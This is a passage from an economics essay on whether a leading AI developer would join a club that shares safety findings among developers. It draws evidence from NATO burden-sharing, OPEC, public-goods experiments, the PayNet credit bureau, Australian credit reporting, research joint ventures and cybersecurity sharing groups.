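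Rules like these can make joining worthwhile for a leader by reducing what it loses. Suppose A could require B and C to use its findings only to repair their own models, and this cut A's loss from 0.3 to 0.1 for each finding it shares with each rival. A would then gain 4 by joining, without receiving any money.

The historical evidence for hierarchy is mixed. *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation* tested Walsh's kind of explanation on Britain's military intelligence relationships with the Soviet Union and the United States during the Second World War, and neither case supported it well. The extent to which the partners recognised each other as democracies better explained how deeply they cooperated. A review of Walsh's book on intelligence sharing, published by the CIA, gives some weight to American control over parts of its partners' services, but most to common interests and signs of lasting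 commitment. So some partners that accept a hierarchy might have shared without one.

### When the great exploit the small

A leader that controls the rules may use them against its rivals. Suppose that, instead of paying A, the club lets it set testing standards. A requires every member to run an expensive laboratory like the one it already has. This costs B and C 50 each and brings A 40 in extra sales, as its rivals raise their prices or delay their products. A now gains 12 by joining. B still gains 26 and C 42. Both stay, because without A they would gain only 0.5 and 13.5.

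Here the leader exploits the followers, the reverse of what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. The rule is also wasteful. B and C could have given A the same benefit by paying it 40 in money, but under the rule they lose 100 between them, and the club's total gain falls from 140 to 80. A could impose burdens of up to 154 before both followers would rather do without it.

Developers outside the club could suffer more if a government adopted the club's standards, since they would bear the cost of complying without receiving any of A's findings. Plans for an AI standards body raise the same concern.

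B and C could let A decide who may see its findings and what they may do with them, but require their own consent to any rule about products or testing. If votes were proportional to contributions, A would have 80 per cent of them and could pass any rule it wanted. Also requiring the support of two of the three developers would let B and C together block A's proposals. MS-ISAC set up an interim board in 2026 which, according to Kizzee, gives members a stronger voice in its decisions.

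Walsh found that a dominant partner can also reassure the others by making itself depend on them. The United States built listening posts jointly with West Germany and divided responsibility for regions of the world with Britain, so it stood to lose if either partner withdrew. A could similarly close one of its own testing programmes and rely on B to do that testing for the whole club. A would then have more to lose by driving B away.

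Each of these safeguards makes control less valuable to A. Suppose A can write only the rules that protect its own findings, and those rules reduce its loss per finding to each rival from 0.3 to 0.2. A still loses 12 by joining, and B and C have to cover that loss in money.

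## Does the largest member pay most? Evidence from alliances and laboratory games

Military alliances are a good place to test the claim that the largest member pays most, because governments publish what they spend on defence. In 1965 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked Olson and Richard Zeckhauser for an argument that would persuade America's NATO allies to spend more. They concluded instead that the allies were following their own interests and that the United States was getting about as much help as it should expect. Zeckhauser (2015) recalled in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* that this conclusion was "extremely disappointing to our superiors".

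### NATO in 1964

Olson's theory predicts that a large country will spend a larger percentage of its income on defence than a small one, not just more money. To test this, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by gross national product (GNP) and by the share of GNP they spent on defence.

| Country | GNP, 1964 ($ billion) | Defence budget (% of GNP) | Rank by GNP | Rank by defence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
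| United States | 569.0 | 9.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 88.9 | 5.5 | 2 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3 | 3 |
| France | 73.4 | 6.7 | 4 | 4 |
| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1 | 5 | 10 |
| Canada | 38.1 | 4.4 | 6 | 8 |
| Netherlands | 15.0 | 4.9 | 7 | 7 |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7 | 8 | 12 |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3 | 9 | 13 |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8 | 10 | 5 |
| Norway | 5.6 | 3.9 | 11 | 11 |
| Greece | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12 | 9 |
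| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7 | 13 | 2 |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7 | 14 | 14 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the gap between a country's two ranks and n is the number of countries, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared gaps in the table add up to 232, so the correlation is 1 − 1,392 / 2,730, or 0.49. If size and burden were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation this high less than one time in twenty. Separate data for 1960 gave a correlation of 0.635. The larger allies also tended to be richer per person, but size and burden were still correlated when Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for that.

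Still, with only 14 countries, a few of them affect the result a great deal. Portugal alone contributes 121 of the 232, and without it the correlation would rise to 0.73. The United States and Luxembourg raise the correlation because they rank first and last on both lists. Without those two, it would fall to 0.19, when a group of twelve needs about 0.51 to pass the same test. The data support the claim that the alliance's largest member carried an unusually heavy burden, but they are much weaker evidence that a medium-sized ally carries more than a small one.

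### When the allies split the bill

NATO also paid for some things jointly, such as pipelines and supply depots. The allies negotiated what percentage of these costs each would pay, so an ally that wanted another pipeline did not have to buy it alone. Olson's theory predicts that large members will not carry a disproportionate burden under such an arrangement. The table compares four allies' shares of the 14 countries' combined income, military budgets and infrastructure costs, calculated from Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960.

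| Country | Share of income | Share of military budgets | Share of infrastructure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Norway paid about half of its proportional share of the military budgets and four times its proportional share of the pipelines and depots. Across all 14 countries, those with larger national incomes tended to spend a smaller percentage of them on infrastructure (correlation −0.54). The same governments faced the same enemy in both cases, but their burdens were very different under the two payment rules.

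The payment rule may not explain the whole difference. The facilities were in continental Europe, and the host countries eventually owned them and earned foreign currency from them. The bills were also small, so a minor ally could gain some prestige cheaply by offering to pay more than its share. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged these incentives but gave more weight to the rule.

An information club could pay for new tests in this way, but the rule would not require A to share the 80 findings it already has.

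### Dues at the United Nations

The United Nations sets each member's assessment by formula, so Olson and Zeckhauser judged willingness to pay by how much of its assessment each country paid. Among 97 members in 1961, the correlation between GNP and this share was 0.40, which would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Members that fell behind risked losing prestige and membership rights, which should have made small countries keener to pay. But poor countries may have found it harder to pay. Olson and Zeckhauser checked income per person for NATO but did not report doing so for the United Nations.

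Their results for foreign aid were less consistent. The correlation between a donor's national income and the share of that income it gave as aid was 0.77 in data for 1960, but only 0.44 in separate data for 12 donors in 1962, slightly too low to be statistically significant. They suspected this was because donors often gave to their own past or present colonies. A government that cares mainly about one former colony gains little from another donor's aid to a different one, so it has less chance to free-ride.

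### Spending that also buys something private

Portugal had the second-smallest economy in the table and the second-heaviest burden. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and the soldiers it raised for that war incidentally added to NATO's strength.

Suppose a brigade costs a small ally 10 and brings it 3 in deterrence, which also protects the rest of the alliance. The small ally will not pay for the brigade. If the brigade also brings it 8 by guarding its own coast or holding a colony, the total benefit is 11, and it will pay regardless of what the other members do. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded, oddly, that an alliance can be better armed when its members distrust one another, because each then has private reasons to keep an army.

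The economist Todd Sandler, with John Forbes, James Murdoch and others, developed this into the *joint-product* account. Military spending produces several things at once. Some, such as nuclear deterrence, protect every ally, while others, such as troops on a particular border, mainly protect the country that pays. NATO relied heavily on American nuclear weapons in its early years, but in 1967 it adopted flexible response, a strategy that gave conventional forces a larger role. An army defending Norway cannot defend Turkey at the same time, so allies had more reason to pay for their own forces. Sandler and his colleagues found that the link between an ally's size and its burden weakened from the late 1960s.

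By 2025 the United States no longer ranked first in defence spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). NATO's estimates put American spending at about 3.2 per cent, behind Poland at 4.5 per cent, Lithuania at 4.0, Latvia at 3.7 and Estonia at 3.4. These four countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their forces would be the first to meet an invasion. The United States still accounted for roughly three-fifths of the alliance's spending and a little over half of its combined GDP, though much of the American budget serves purposes outside Europe.

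Fear may also have reduced free-riding. Olson and Zeckhauser expected allies to share burdens more evenly in an all-out war or a time of great insecurity, when a country may want so much defence that it does not cut back when its allies help. Britain, for example, kept up its own war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American strength grew.

In The Hague in June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise spending on defence and security to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent is to go to core military needs, and up to 1.5 per cent may go to related items such as infrastructure and cyber defence. If everyone complied, a common percentage would remove the pattern that Olson and Zeckhauser found. They had warned that American appeals for fairness would be divisive and not work. Yet NATO estimated that every member with armed forces would reach the earlier target of 2 per cent in 2025, and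 Spain, Italy and Canada, all far from the Russian land border, spent almost exactly that. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the target and how much to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 or President Trump's doubts about defending allies that spend too little.

The joint-product account fits searching for failures better than it fits telling rivals about them, because searching makes a developer's own product safer.

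### Saudi Arabia and the price of oil

Oil producers are a closer comparison to AI developers than NATO members are, because oil producers and AI developers both compete with one another for the same customers. All members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) benefit from a high oil price, but some of them have to pump less to keep it high. Zeckhauser pointed out that Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts.

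Suppose oil sells for $60 a barrel and costs almost nothing to pump, and a cut of a million barrels a day would raise the price by $8. A country that produces ten million barrels a day would lose $60 million a day in sales and gain $72 million on the nine million barrels it still sold. A country that produces two million would also lose $60 million but gain only $8 million. The large producer therefore makes the cut, and the small one earns an extra $16 million a day without cutting its own output.

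This arrangement lasts only while it suits the large producer. Zeckhauser, writing in 2015, noted that Saudi Arabia had recently decided to pump heavily, probably to hurt Russia and Iran. The oil price collapsed and, in his judgement, OPEC effectively fell apart, although its members agreed on new cuts in 2016. He gave no production figures, so the example illustrates the theory but does not test it. It does show that the largest member of a group of rivals can stop supporting the others when it has something to gain by hurting a competitor.

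Zeckhauser also thought that unequal members have more trouble agreeing on what is fair. He imagined four farmers who each graze four sheep on a common pasture that can feed only twelve. They would probably settle on three sheep each, because nobody has a good case for any other split. But if one farmer has three sheep, another has six, another keeps a larger breed and the last has an elephant, each can propose a principle that favours himself. The farmer with three sheep can point to how little grass they eat, and the elephant's owner can point to how much money it earns. They never agree, and the pasture is ruined. Members of an information club could similarly argue over whether to measure contributions by the findings shared, the effort behind them or the harm they prevent.

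### Groups of three in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can decide how much each player gains from the common good, so there are no colonies or borders to complicate the result. Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, recruited 81 people in Amsterdam and put them in groups of three. Each player received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and chose how many to contribute to a common fund. A player who contributed c tokens earned

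20 − c + α × (the group's total contribution)

In ordinary groups α was 0.5 for everyone, so a player lost half a token on each one contributed, while the group as a whole received 1.5. In privileged groups one player had an α of 1.5. This high-benefit player gained half a token on each one contributed, and so had a reason to contribute everything even if the others gave nothing. The table shows what the players in a privileged group could earn in a round.

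| Who contributes all 20 tokens | High-benefit player earns | Each low-benefit player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 20 |
| Only the high-benefit player | 30 | 30 |
| All three | 90 | 30 |

If the low-benefit players join in, the group earns 150 instead of 90, but all the extra 60 goes to the high-benefit player. In an ordinary group, full cooperation raises each player's earnings from 20 to 30.

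In two of the experiment's four versions, players could also punish one another after seeing everyone's contributions. A player could pay one token to take three away from somebody else. Earlier experiments had found that such punishment greatly increased contributions. The next table gives the averages per round.

| | Ordinary groups | Ordinary groups with punishment | Privileged groups | Privileged groups with punishment |
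|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's total contribution (out of 60) | 12.6 | 47.2 | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| High-benefit player's contribution | – | – | 17.0 | 18.4 |
| Each low-benefit player's contribution | 4.2 | 15.7 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| High-benefit player's earnings | – | – | 42.0 | 52.4 |
| Each low-benefit player's earnings | 22.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 24.2 |

Without punishment, the result looks much as Olson would have expected. The high-benefit player supplied about two-thirds of the fund, and the others earned more than they would have in an ordinary group. But the high-benefit players did not contribute everything, and they gave less after rounds in which the others had given little, even though they lost half a token for each token they held back. Olson had not expected small members to believe a large member's threat to contribute less. The high-benefit players carried out that threat, but this did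 not stop the low-benefit players' contributions from falling.

Punishment almost quadrupled contributions in ordinary groups but raised them by only about 40 per cent in privileged ones. With punishment, privileged groups contributed less than ordinary groups, though with only six groups of each kind the difference could be due to chance. All three players contributed everything in 35.5 per cent of rounds in ordinary groups and in 6.7 per cent in privileged groups.

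Reuben and Riedl found two reasons for this. High-benefit players punished the others without much regard to who had contributed more, though they eased off when everybody gave the maximum. Low-benefit players who were caught giving nothing raised their contributions only about half as much as they would have in an ordinary group. They may have felt they did not deserve punishment for declining to make the best-paid player richer. Low-benefit players also punished the high-benefit player, especially in the early rounds, apparently just for benefiting more.

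Punishment raised the high-benefit players' earnings by about 10 tokens a round. It lowered the low-benefit players' earnings by about 4, to no more than they made in ordinary groups. A leader that pushes for penalties in an information club may meet similar resentment if it also profits most from the rules.

### Generosity, skill and money

A high-benefit player who contributes 20 tokens may be generous or may want the profit, and the others cannot tell which. *Leading with(out) Sacrifice* (Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2009) compared two settings in which one team member had a stronger incentive to contribute than the rest. In one, contributing still required a sacrifice from the strong player, and in the other, contributing was always profitable for that player. The other members were more inclined to cooperate when the strong player had to make a sacrifice. If AI developers react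 like this, B and C may respond better to findings that A clearly gave up an advantage to share than to findings that A was glad to get rid of.

The source of a player's strength also matters. Kölle (2015), in *Heterogeneity and cooperation*, compared groups in which one member valued the common good more with groups in which one member was better at providing it. Unequal valuations reduced cooperation and made punishment less effective, while unequal ability increased contributions and made them more stable.

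Reuben and Riedl's game can be adapted to suggest why. Suppose all three players value the good equally, but each token the skilled player contributes earns each player 1.5 instead of 0.5. The table lists each player's earnings, with the skilled player's first.

| Why one player is strong | Only the strong player contributes | All three contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Values the good more | 30, 30, 30 | 90, 30, 30 |
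| Is better at providing it | 30, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

In both cases, the two weaker players earn the same whether or not they contribute together. But their contributions create a large inequality in the top row and remove one in the bottom row, so people who dislike unequal outcomes have a reason to hold back in the first case and to contribute in the second. The leader of an information club is more like the skilled player, which suggests that the followers may cooperate but leaves open whether the leader will share.

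Skill and resources may belong to different members. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) varied skill and resources in a mathematical model and an experiment. Groups did best when the more productive players also had more to contribute. When the less productive players had more, cooperation quickly broke down. Players who reciprocate threaten to stop cooperating with anyone who stops first. Hauser and colleagues noted that reciprocity therefore requires players to be equal enough to face similar consequences.

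The threat can fail, as an example with invented figures shows. Two developers have a combined budget of 40 and can put it into a joint project. Each unit the skilled developer contributes produces 1.8 units of value, and each unit from the other produces 1.2. They split the total value equally.

| Skilled developer's budget | Other developer's budget | Value if both contribute everything | Skilled developer's gain | Other developer's gain |
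|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 66 | 3 | 23 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 54 | 17 | −3 |

In the bottom row, the rich but unskilled developer contributes 30 and gets back 27. The threat that its partner will stop contributing does not deter it, because it would be better off if both stopped. They could still agree on a smaller contribution from the rich developer, or the skilled one could give up some of its 17. In the top row, both developers gain from full cooperation, and the project creates more value than it would with equal budgets.

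Experiments on inequality have had mixed results. Reuben and Riedl listed studies finding that unequal endowments reduced contributions, increased them, or had no effect. A later review, *The negative effects of inequality on Social Capital* (Xu, 2023), found compelling evidence that inequality undermines trust and discourages cooperation. Results from Kölle and from Hauser and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on what the members have unequal amounts of, which may help to explain the disagreement.

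### When a contribution can be withheld

An ally cannot easily exclude the others from the protection it provides. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that once NATO is defending France and Germany against a Soviet attack, defending Belgium costs almost nothing more. The laboratory games work the same way, since every token in the common fund pays all three players.

A small change to Reuben and Riedl's rules would make their game more like an information club. Suppose the high-benefit player still earns 1.5 for each token it spends, but can then decide whether the other two receive their 0.5. If sharing cost it even 0.1 per token for each rival, sharing would cut its earnings from 30 to 26, so the player that supports the group in the original game would give the others nothing.

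The ability to withhold also changes the bargaining. Olson and Zeckhauser gave two reasons why the United States could not credibly threaten to abandon its allies. If it disarmed, it might irreversibly lose its independence to the Soviet Union, and if an ally fell, the enemy would grow stronger. They contrasted this with an industry of a few large firms, in which each firm benefits when a competitor goes bankrupt.

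AI developers share a reputation but compete for customers. Refusing to share a finding is far less dangerous for A than disarming would have been for the United States, because A can still change its mind next month.

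## Do the best-informed firms stay out? Evidence from credit, research and security

Lenders resemble A, the developer with 80 findings, more closely than NATO's members do, because only lenders can withhold what they have from one another. Researchers can also see when each lender joined a credit bureau and what its business looked like beforehand.

### Who joined an American credit bureau, and when

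PayNet is a credit bureau for lenders that finance trucks, copiers, farm machinery and other equipment for small American businesses. Before it opened in 2001, these lenders often had to phone or fax a competitor to find out how an applicant had repaid earlier loans (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, *Information Sharing and Lender Specialization*, 2016).

A lender that joins PayNet must share all its past, present and future records. PayNet takes them directly from the lender's computers, audits them, checks them against public filings and expels members that misreport. It sells nothing to outsiders. Members pay for each file they look up and cannot download the whole collection, so a lender cannot join, copy everything and leave.

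Liberti and colleagues used PayNet to test their idea that a lender weighs its advantage in its home markets against the chance to enter new ones. They studied 218 lenders that joined between 2001 and 2014, including eight of the ten largest in the business. They picked 20,000 borrowers at random and traced more than 400,000 of their contracts. Because new members hand over old records, the researchers could study each lender as it was before it joined.

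Liberti and colleagues could not directly observe how much a lender knows that its rivals don't, so they used the *switch rate*, the proportion of borrowers who leave their lender from one quarter to the next. Rivals that know little about a lender's customers cannot safely make them offers, so few customers leave. The typical rate was 3 per cent a quarter, about half the rate for credit cards. The researchers calculated the rate in each lender's home markets and in the markets it could most easily enter, those for the same kind of equipment in other regions.

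They then estimated how a lender's characteristics affected the time it took to join, which averaged 5.2 years. The table converts their estimates into percentages. The first four rows compare lenders one standard deviation apart, a typical difference, and the last row compares specialists with all other lenders.

| Characteristic of the lender | Time taken to join |
|---|---|
| More switching in its home markets | 39% shorter |
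| More switching in the markets it could enter | 35% longer |
| Larger loan portfolio | 51% shorter |
| Larger share of its home markets | 50% longer |
| Finances three or fewer kinds of equipment | 140% longer |

Size and knowledge had opposite effects on when lenders joined. Large lenders joined early, while lenders that dominated their home markets or specialised in a few kinds of equipment joined late. A specialist in logging machinery, even a small one, is the leader in an information club because it knows things about its borrowers that a national bank does not.

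The result for size is less certain than the result for knowledge. The estimates in the table count a lender once for every year it waited. When Liberti and colleagues counted each lender only once, neither portfolio size nor market share made a clear difference. Specialists still joined later, and so did lenders whose home customers seldom switched.

PayNet has records only from lenders that eventually joined, so the study omits any lenders that stayed out for good because they already knew so much. It shows that well-informed lenders delayed joining, but it probably understates how many refused.

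The large lenders had practical reasons to join. They tend to approve loans with statistical models, which improve with more data. De Lage Landen, one of the 15 largest, expected that lenders that built models from PayNet's records would make better decisions and gain a competitive advantage. Wells Fargo said that the bureau would work only if significant companies contributed, and that "somebody has to take a leap of faith". It was prepared to go first, much like the member of Olson's privileged group that does not wait for the others. In all, 23 lenders joined in 2001 and 2002, before they could know what they would get back.

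The earlier paper by Liberti and colleagues suggests that small and large lenders gained different things from joining PayNet. In the year after joining, small lenders lent in 16 per cent more states and 17.5 per cent more industries. Large lenders hardly expanded in either way, but the share of small firms among their clients rose by more than a third. PayNet had given the large lenders reliable records on the kind of borrower that small lenders traditionally know best.

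So a large lender had a lot to learn, because it owned the models but lacked the local knowledge. An AI developer with plenty of computing power but a weak testing team would be in a similar position. It might be eager to join a club that a small developer with an excellent testing team would rather avoid.

### The pressure on lenders outside

Lenders that stayed out of PayNet could lose borrowers they shared with a member. Suppose a haulage company borrows from two lenders, and only one of them joins. Other members can now see that the company pays on time and offer it a loan. Liberti and colleagues found that once another lender had shared a borrower's file, the borrower's chance of leaving a non-member in any quarter rose by 0.7 percentage points, an increase of almost 25% on the usual rate.

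The losses grew as the bureau did. When the number of members in a non-member's home markets rose 2.7-fold, the non-member lost about an eighth of its market share. The proportion of its borrowers that left each quarter rose by half a percentage point, and so did the proportion of its contracts that were behind on payments, since the members were taking its better customers. (The paper describes these as the effects of a doubling. But it measures membership in natural logarithms, and one unit on that scale is a factor of 2.7.)

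This pressure led outside lenders to join. Where home-market membership was higher by a typical amount, again one standard deviation, lenders took 63 per cent less time to join, and the effect was stronger for those already losing many borrowers. Citibank compared the bureau to the networks that let one bank's customers use another bank's cash machines. Banks that joined such a network had an advantage over those that didn't, and soon nearly all had joined.

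The leader's gains and losses from sharing help explain why a lender would share its customer files after refusing for years. Each time another lender shared a file on one of those customers, the holdout had one less secret to lose. Similarly, A would join without payment if its rivals already knew most of its 80 findings.

AI developers may not face the same pressure. In a typical market, only about a fifth of borrowers dealt with just one PayNet lender, so most of what a lender knew could reach the bureau through another lender. B and C, however, cannot reveal A's 80 findings by sharing their own 20. They would have to discover the same failures themselves, and until they did, A could stay outside the club and keep its findings private. A would face more pressure if its customers began to prefer developers that belonged to the club.

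The PayNet study also gives a rough idea of the competitive loss. A typical increase in membership raised a market's switch rate by 12 per cent of a standard deviation and lowered the largest lender's share by 6 per cent of a standard deviation. Competition increased only modestly, but these are averages across whole markets, so a specialist with an unusually profitable niche could have lost much more.

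### Concentrated banking and the Australian majors

Bruhn, Farazi and Kanz (2013), in *Bank competition, concentration, and credit reporting*, compared countries and found that a credit bureau is significantly less likely to exist where banking is more concentrated in a few big banks. This suggests that large lenders are not always keen to share. A bureau is also less likely where new banks can enter easily, presumably because established banks fear helping newcomers.

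They ran the same comparison for public credit registries, which banks must join by law, and found no significant link with either concentration or ease of entry. This makes their explanation more convincing, because if big banks merely tended to operate in countries that neglect credit records, registries should have been scarce there too. In a World Bank article, *Credit Reporting under the Shadow of Big Banks*, Farazi and Kanz argued that very large banks have the most to lose from sharing their extensive information with smaller competitors.

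This seems to contradict the PayNet result because the two kinds of large lender knew different things. The ten largest equipment lenders made about 60 per cent of the loans, but knowledge of small borrowers was scattered among specialists in particular regions and machines. In a country where a few banks hold most people's accounts, those banks are both the largest lenders and the best informed. They already know most borrowers, so they would learn little from a bureau.

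Australia's four major banks were in this position. Until 2014 the country's credit bureaus held mainly negative information, such as defaults. A reform then allowed, but did not require, lenders to share fuller records, including whether customers made each payment on time. Two years later, only three of several hundred credit providers were sharing under the scheme, and none was a major bank. The online lender RateSetter gave these figures to the trade publication MPA for its article *No major bank has yet adopted comprehensive credit reporting, two years in*.

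The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, concluded that if Commonwealth Bank shared its full data, this would help other lenders tell good borrowers from bad more than it would help the bank itself, according to BIIA's *Banks Are Quiet on Progress of Move to Comprehensive Credit Reporting*, a summary of a newspaper report. BIIA added that staying out also carried risks, because banks that did so would attract riskier borrowers as more data entered the system.

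In 2017 the government promised to make sharing compulsory unless lenders voluntarily provided 40 per cent of the data by the end of the year, as the law firm Allens (2018) recounted. The lenders missed the target. Finextra's *Australian fintech industry backs mandated positive credit reporting* reported that the government's plan required the four major banks to have half their data ready by July 2018 and all of it a year later. Several small online lenders had already decided to share voluntarily.

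The threat of compulsion worked before the bill became law. By the time a Senate committee examined the bill in 2018, National Australia Bank was sharing and the other three major banks had built the systems to do so. The chairman of the lenders' industry association told the committee that other lenders had joined, or were about to, because the big banks would have to. Most consumer lenders were already sharing when the compulsory scheme began in July 2021, according to Allens' *Mandatory CCR is here* (2021). In the Australian Treasury's *Review of Australia's Credit Reporting Framework* (2024), an independent reviewer recommended no major extension of the compulsory scheme because voluntary participation was strong enough.

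The Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* includes an example of competitive loss from the Senate hearings. After National Australia Bank and HSBC shared their records, an online lender found that it could charge most of those banks' customers less. The customers saved up to $1,000 over a loan of three to five years, according to the association's chairman. They benefited, but a rival had used the banks' own information to make them a better offer.

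The majors may also have been slowed by having to build new reporting systems, and by a disagreement between lenders and consumer groups over how to record customers who had arranged smaller payments because of financial hardship. Nearly all of the small lenders held back too, as one would expect if they had little to learn from one another, just as B may leave a club once A has gone. The Australian government needed to compel only four banks because their records made the bureau worth joining for everyone else.

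### Joint research between unequal firms

Firms choose their partners in a joint research venture, so the pairs that form show whether unequal firms avoid each other. *Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVS* (Röller, Siebert and Tombak, 2007) studied ventures registered under the National Cooperative Research Act, a 1984 American law that reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. It used an *endogenous switching model*, which jointly estimates whether firms choose to cooperate and how they behave in either case, because firms that cooperate may have been different from the start. The results supported the hypothesis that firms of different sizes have less incentive to form ventures, and showed that sharing costs is an important reason to join one.

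A European study, *Information Sharing, Research Coordination and Membership of Research Joint Ventures* (Barba Navaretti, Bussoli and colleagues, 2002), reached a different conclusion about size. It began with a model in which inequality has two opposite effects. A firm with lower costs would rather keep a discovery to itself than share it with a weaker rival, so inequality makes sharing less attractive. But a venture can also save money by closing one of two laboratories that do the same work, which leaves the pair with one chance of a discovery instead of two. An unequal pair loses less by giving up the extra chance, because its low-cost member earns a good profit even if the research fails.

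An example with invented figures shows both effects. Two firms sell the same product, and its price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. In an equal pair, each firm can at first make a unit for 6. In an unequal pair, one can make it for 5 and the other for 7. A laboratory has an even chance of discovering a method that cuts the cost of a unit to 3. If the firms do not cooperate, each runs a laboratory and keeps what it discovers. In a venture, they share any discovery, split the research costs equally and run one or two laboratories, whichever brings them more profit.

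| Cost of a laboratory | Pair | Low-cost firm's gain from the venture | High-cost firm's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Unequal | −0.89 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Unequal | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

(In the equal pair, neither firm has lower costs, so the two gains are the same.)

When laboratories are cheap, the venture keeps both open, and its only benefit is shared discoveries. The low-cost firm loses 0.89, because any discovery ends its lead, and it would need a payment to take part. When laboratories are expensive, the venture closes one. That saves 3, enough for the low-cost firm to gain even though it still loses its lead whenever the research succeeds.

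An AI developer in A's position could save money this way by testing future models jointly with B and C, but it could not save money on findings it already has. Developers may therefore agree to run new tests together long before the leader is willing to share its old results.

To test the model, Barba Navaretti and colleagues compared 148 pairs of firms that had joined the same venture under Eureka, a European research programme, in the mid-1990s with 500 random pairs from the same group of firms that had not worked together. Other things being equal, a pair was most likely to cooperate when the smaller firm's sales were about 40 per cent of the larger one's. If we take their curve literally, two firms with equal sales were less likely to cooperate than two firms where one was ten times as large as the other, which is hard to reconcile with the American result.

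The European evidence on inequality is fairly weak, however. The pattern was statistically significant for sales but not for number of employees. The average sales ratio was almost the same for the real pairs (0.253) and the random ones (0.249). Every firm in the sample had joined at least one venture, so the study provides no evidence about firms that avoid them altogether.

The evidence that competitors cooperate was much clearer. About 35 per cent of the real pairs came from the same narrow industry, compared with 5 per cent of the random pairs. One explanation, from Barba Navaretti and colleagues, is that firms making products people use together, such as printers and ink, may share discoveries without a formal venture because each benefits when the other improves. Rivals lack this incentive, so they need an agreement. This suggests that competition need not prevent AI developers from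 cooperating, provided that the agreement gives each firm something it could not get otherwise.

Neither study settles whether the best-informed firm stays out, because sales and employees measure a firm's size, not its knowledge. A large firm may join a small one because the small one knows something the large one does not.

### Why the strongest firms may avoid clusters

Firms also share knowledge, often unwillingly, by locating near one another. Employees take what they know to new jobs, and suppliers serve several competitors. Economists had long studied how firms benefit from such clusters. Shaver and Flyer (2000), in *Agglomeration economies, firm heterogeneity, and foreign direct investment in the United States*, pointed out that each firm also contributes to them. A firm with the best technology and the best-trained staff has little to learn from its neighbours and a lot to lose to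 them, whereas a weak firm has little to lose. Strong firms should therefore locate away from other firms, and clusters should attract mostly weak ones.

Shaver and Flyer tested this on foreign companies that built new factories in the United States. These companies could choose their locations freely because they weren't taking over existing plants. Where they built and which factories survived both supported the argument. The study of survival matters because a cluster that attracts weak firms may look harmful even if it helps every firm in it, so simply comparing factories inside and outside clusters could mislead.

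Later evidence supports the half of the argument about learning. In *Agglomerations and firm performance*, Hervas-Oliver and Sempere-Ripoll analysed 6,697 firms and found that being in a cluster made firms more innovative overall, with the least innovative firms gaining the most. The most innovative firms may just have gained less, so this does not show that they lost anything.

These studies come closer than those on joint ventures to measuring what a firm knows, since they measure technology and innovation rather than sales. But a developer in an information club can choose what to tell, unlike a firm with a factory in a cluster, which can't control which secrets its departing engineers take with them. The same fear might therefore lead the developer to share selectively rather than stay out.

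### A club for large banks and a rule for antivirus companies

In 2016 eight of the largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup, dealt with unequal membership by setting up a smaller group to defend against cyberattacks. American financial firms already exchanged warnings through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which had thousands of members, from global banks to small credit unions. The new group, the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center, was to work closely with the government on attacks that could threaten the whole financial system.

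The banks had formed a club of equals. To see why this might appeal to them, suppose eight banks have 12 findings each, with none in common. As before, a bank gains 1 from each finding it learns and loses 0.3 each time a rival learns one of its own. Each bank learns 84 findings and loses 25.2, for a net gain of 58.8. Equal members all gain from full sharing as long as the loss per finding per rival is below 1, so nobody has to be paid to join.

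Now suppose a small bank with one finding asks to join. Each of the eight would learn one more finding and lose 3.6, so they would turn it away. They would let it in only if each finding they gave it brought them at least 0.22 in greater safety, for instance by making an attack through the small bank less likely. However, the large banks created the new group under FS-ISAC and remained members of the larger organisation, so they could share some information with everyone and the rest only with each other.

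The example rests on a guess about the banks' motives. Large banks also run systems that small ones do not, such as those that settle trades and payments between other institutions, and attacks on these systems may require a separate group even if free-riding is not a concern. The new group shows that the strongest members may join two clubs and share more with the smaller one, but it does not show that the best-informed firm stays out.

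In the other event, followers took without giving. VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, lets people upload a suspicious file and see whether dozens of antivirus programs consider it harmful. Security companies could also pay to receive the results automatically. Some newer companies did so without adding their own scanners, and could use their competitors' verdicts to improve their products. In May 2016, VirusTotal announced that a company would have to put its scanner on the public site to keep receiving the others' results. New scanners also had to pass independent tests.

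At least one prominent newcomer accepted the terms. CrowdStrike, an American company founded in 2011, added a scanner to VirusTotal that August.

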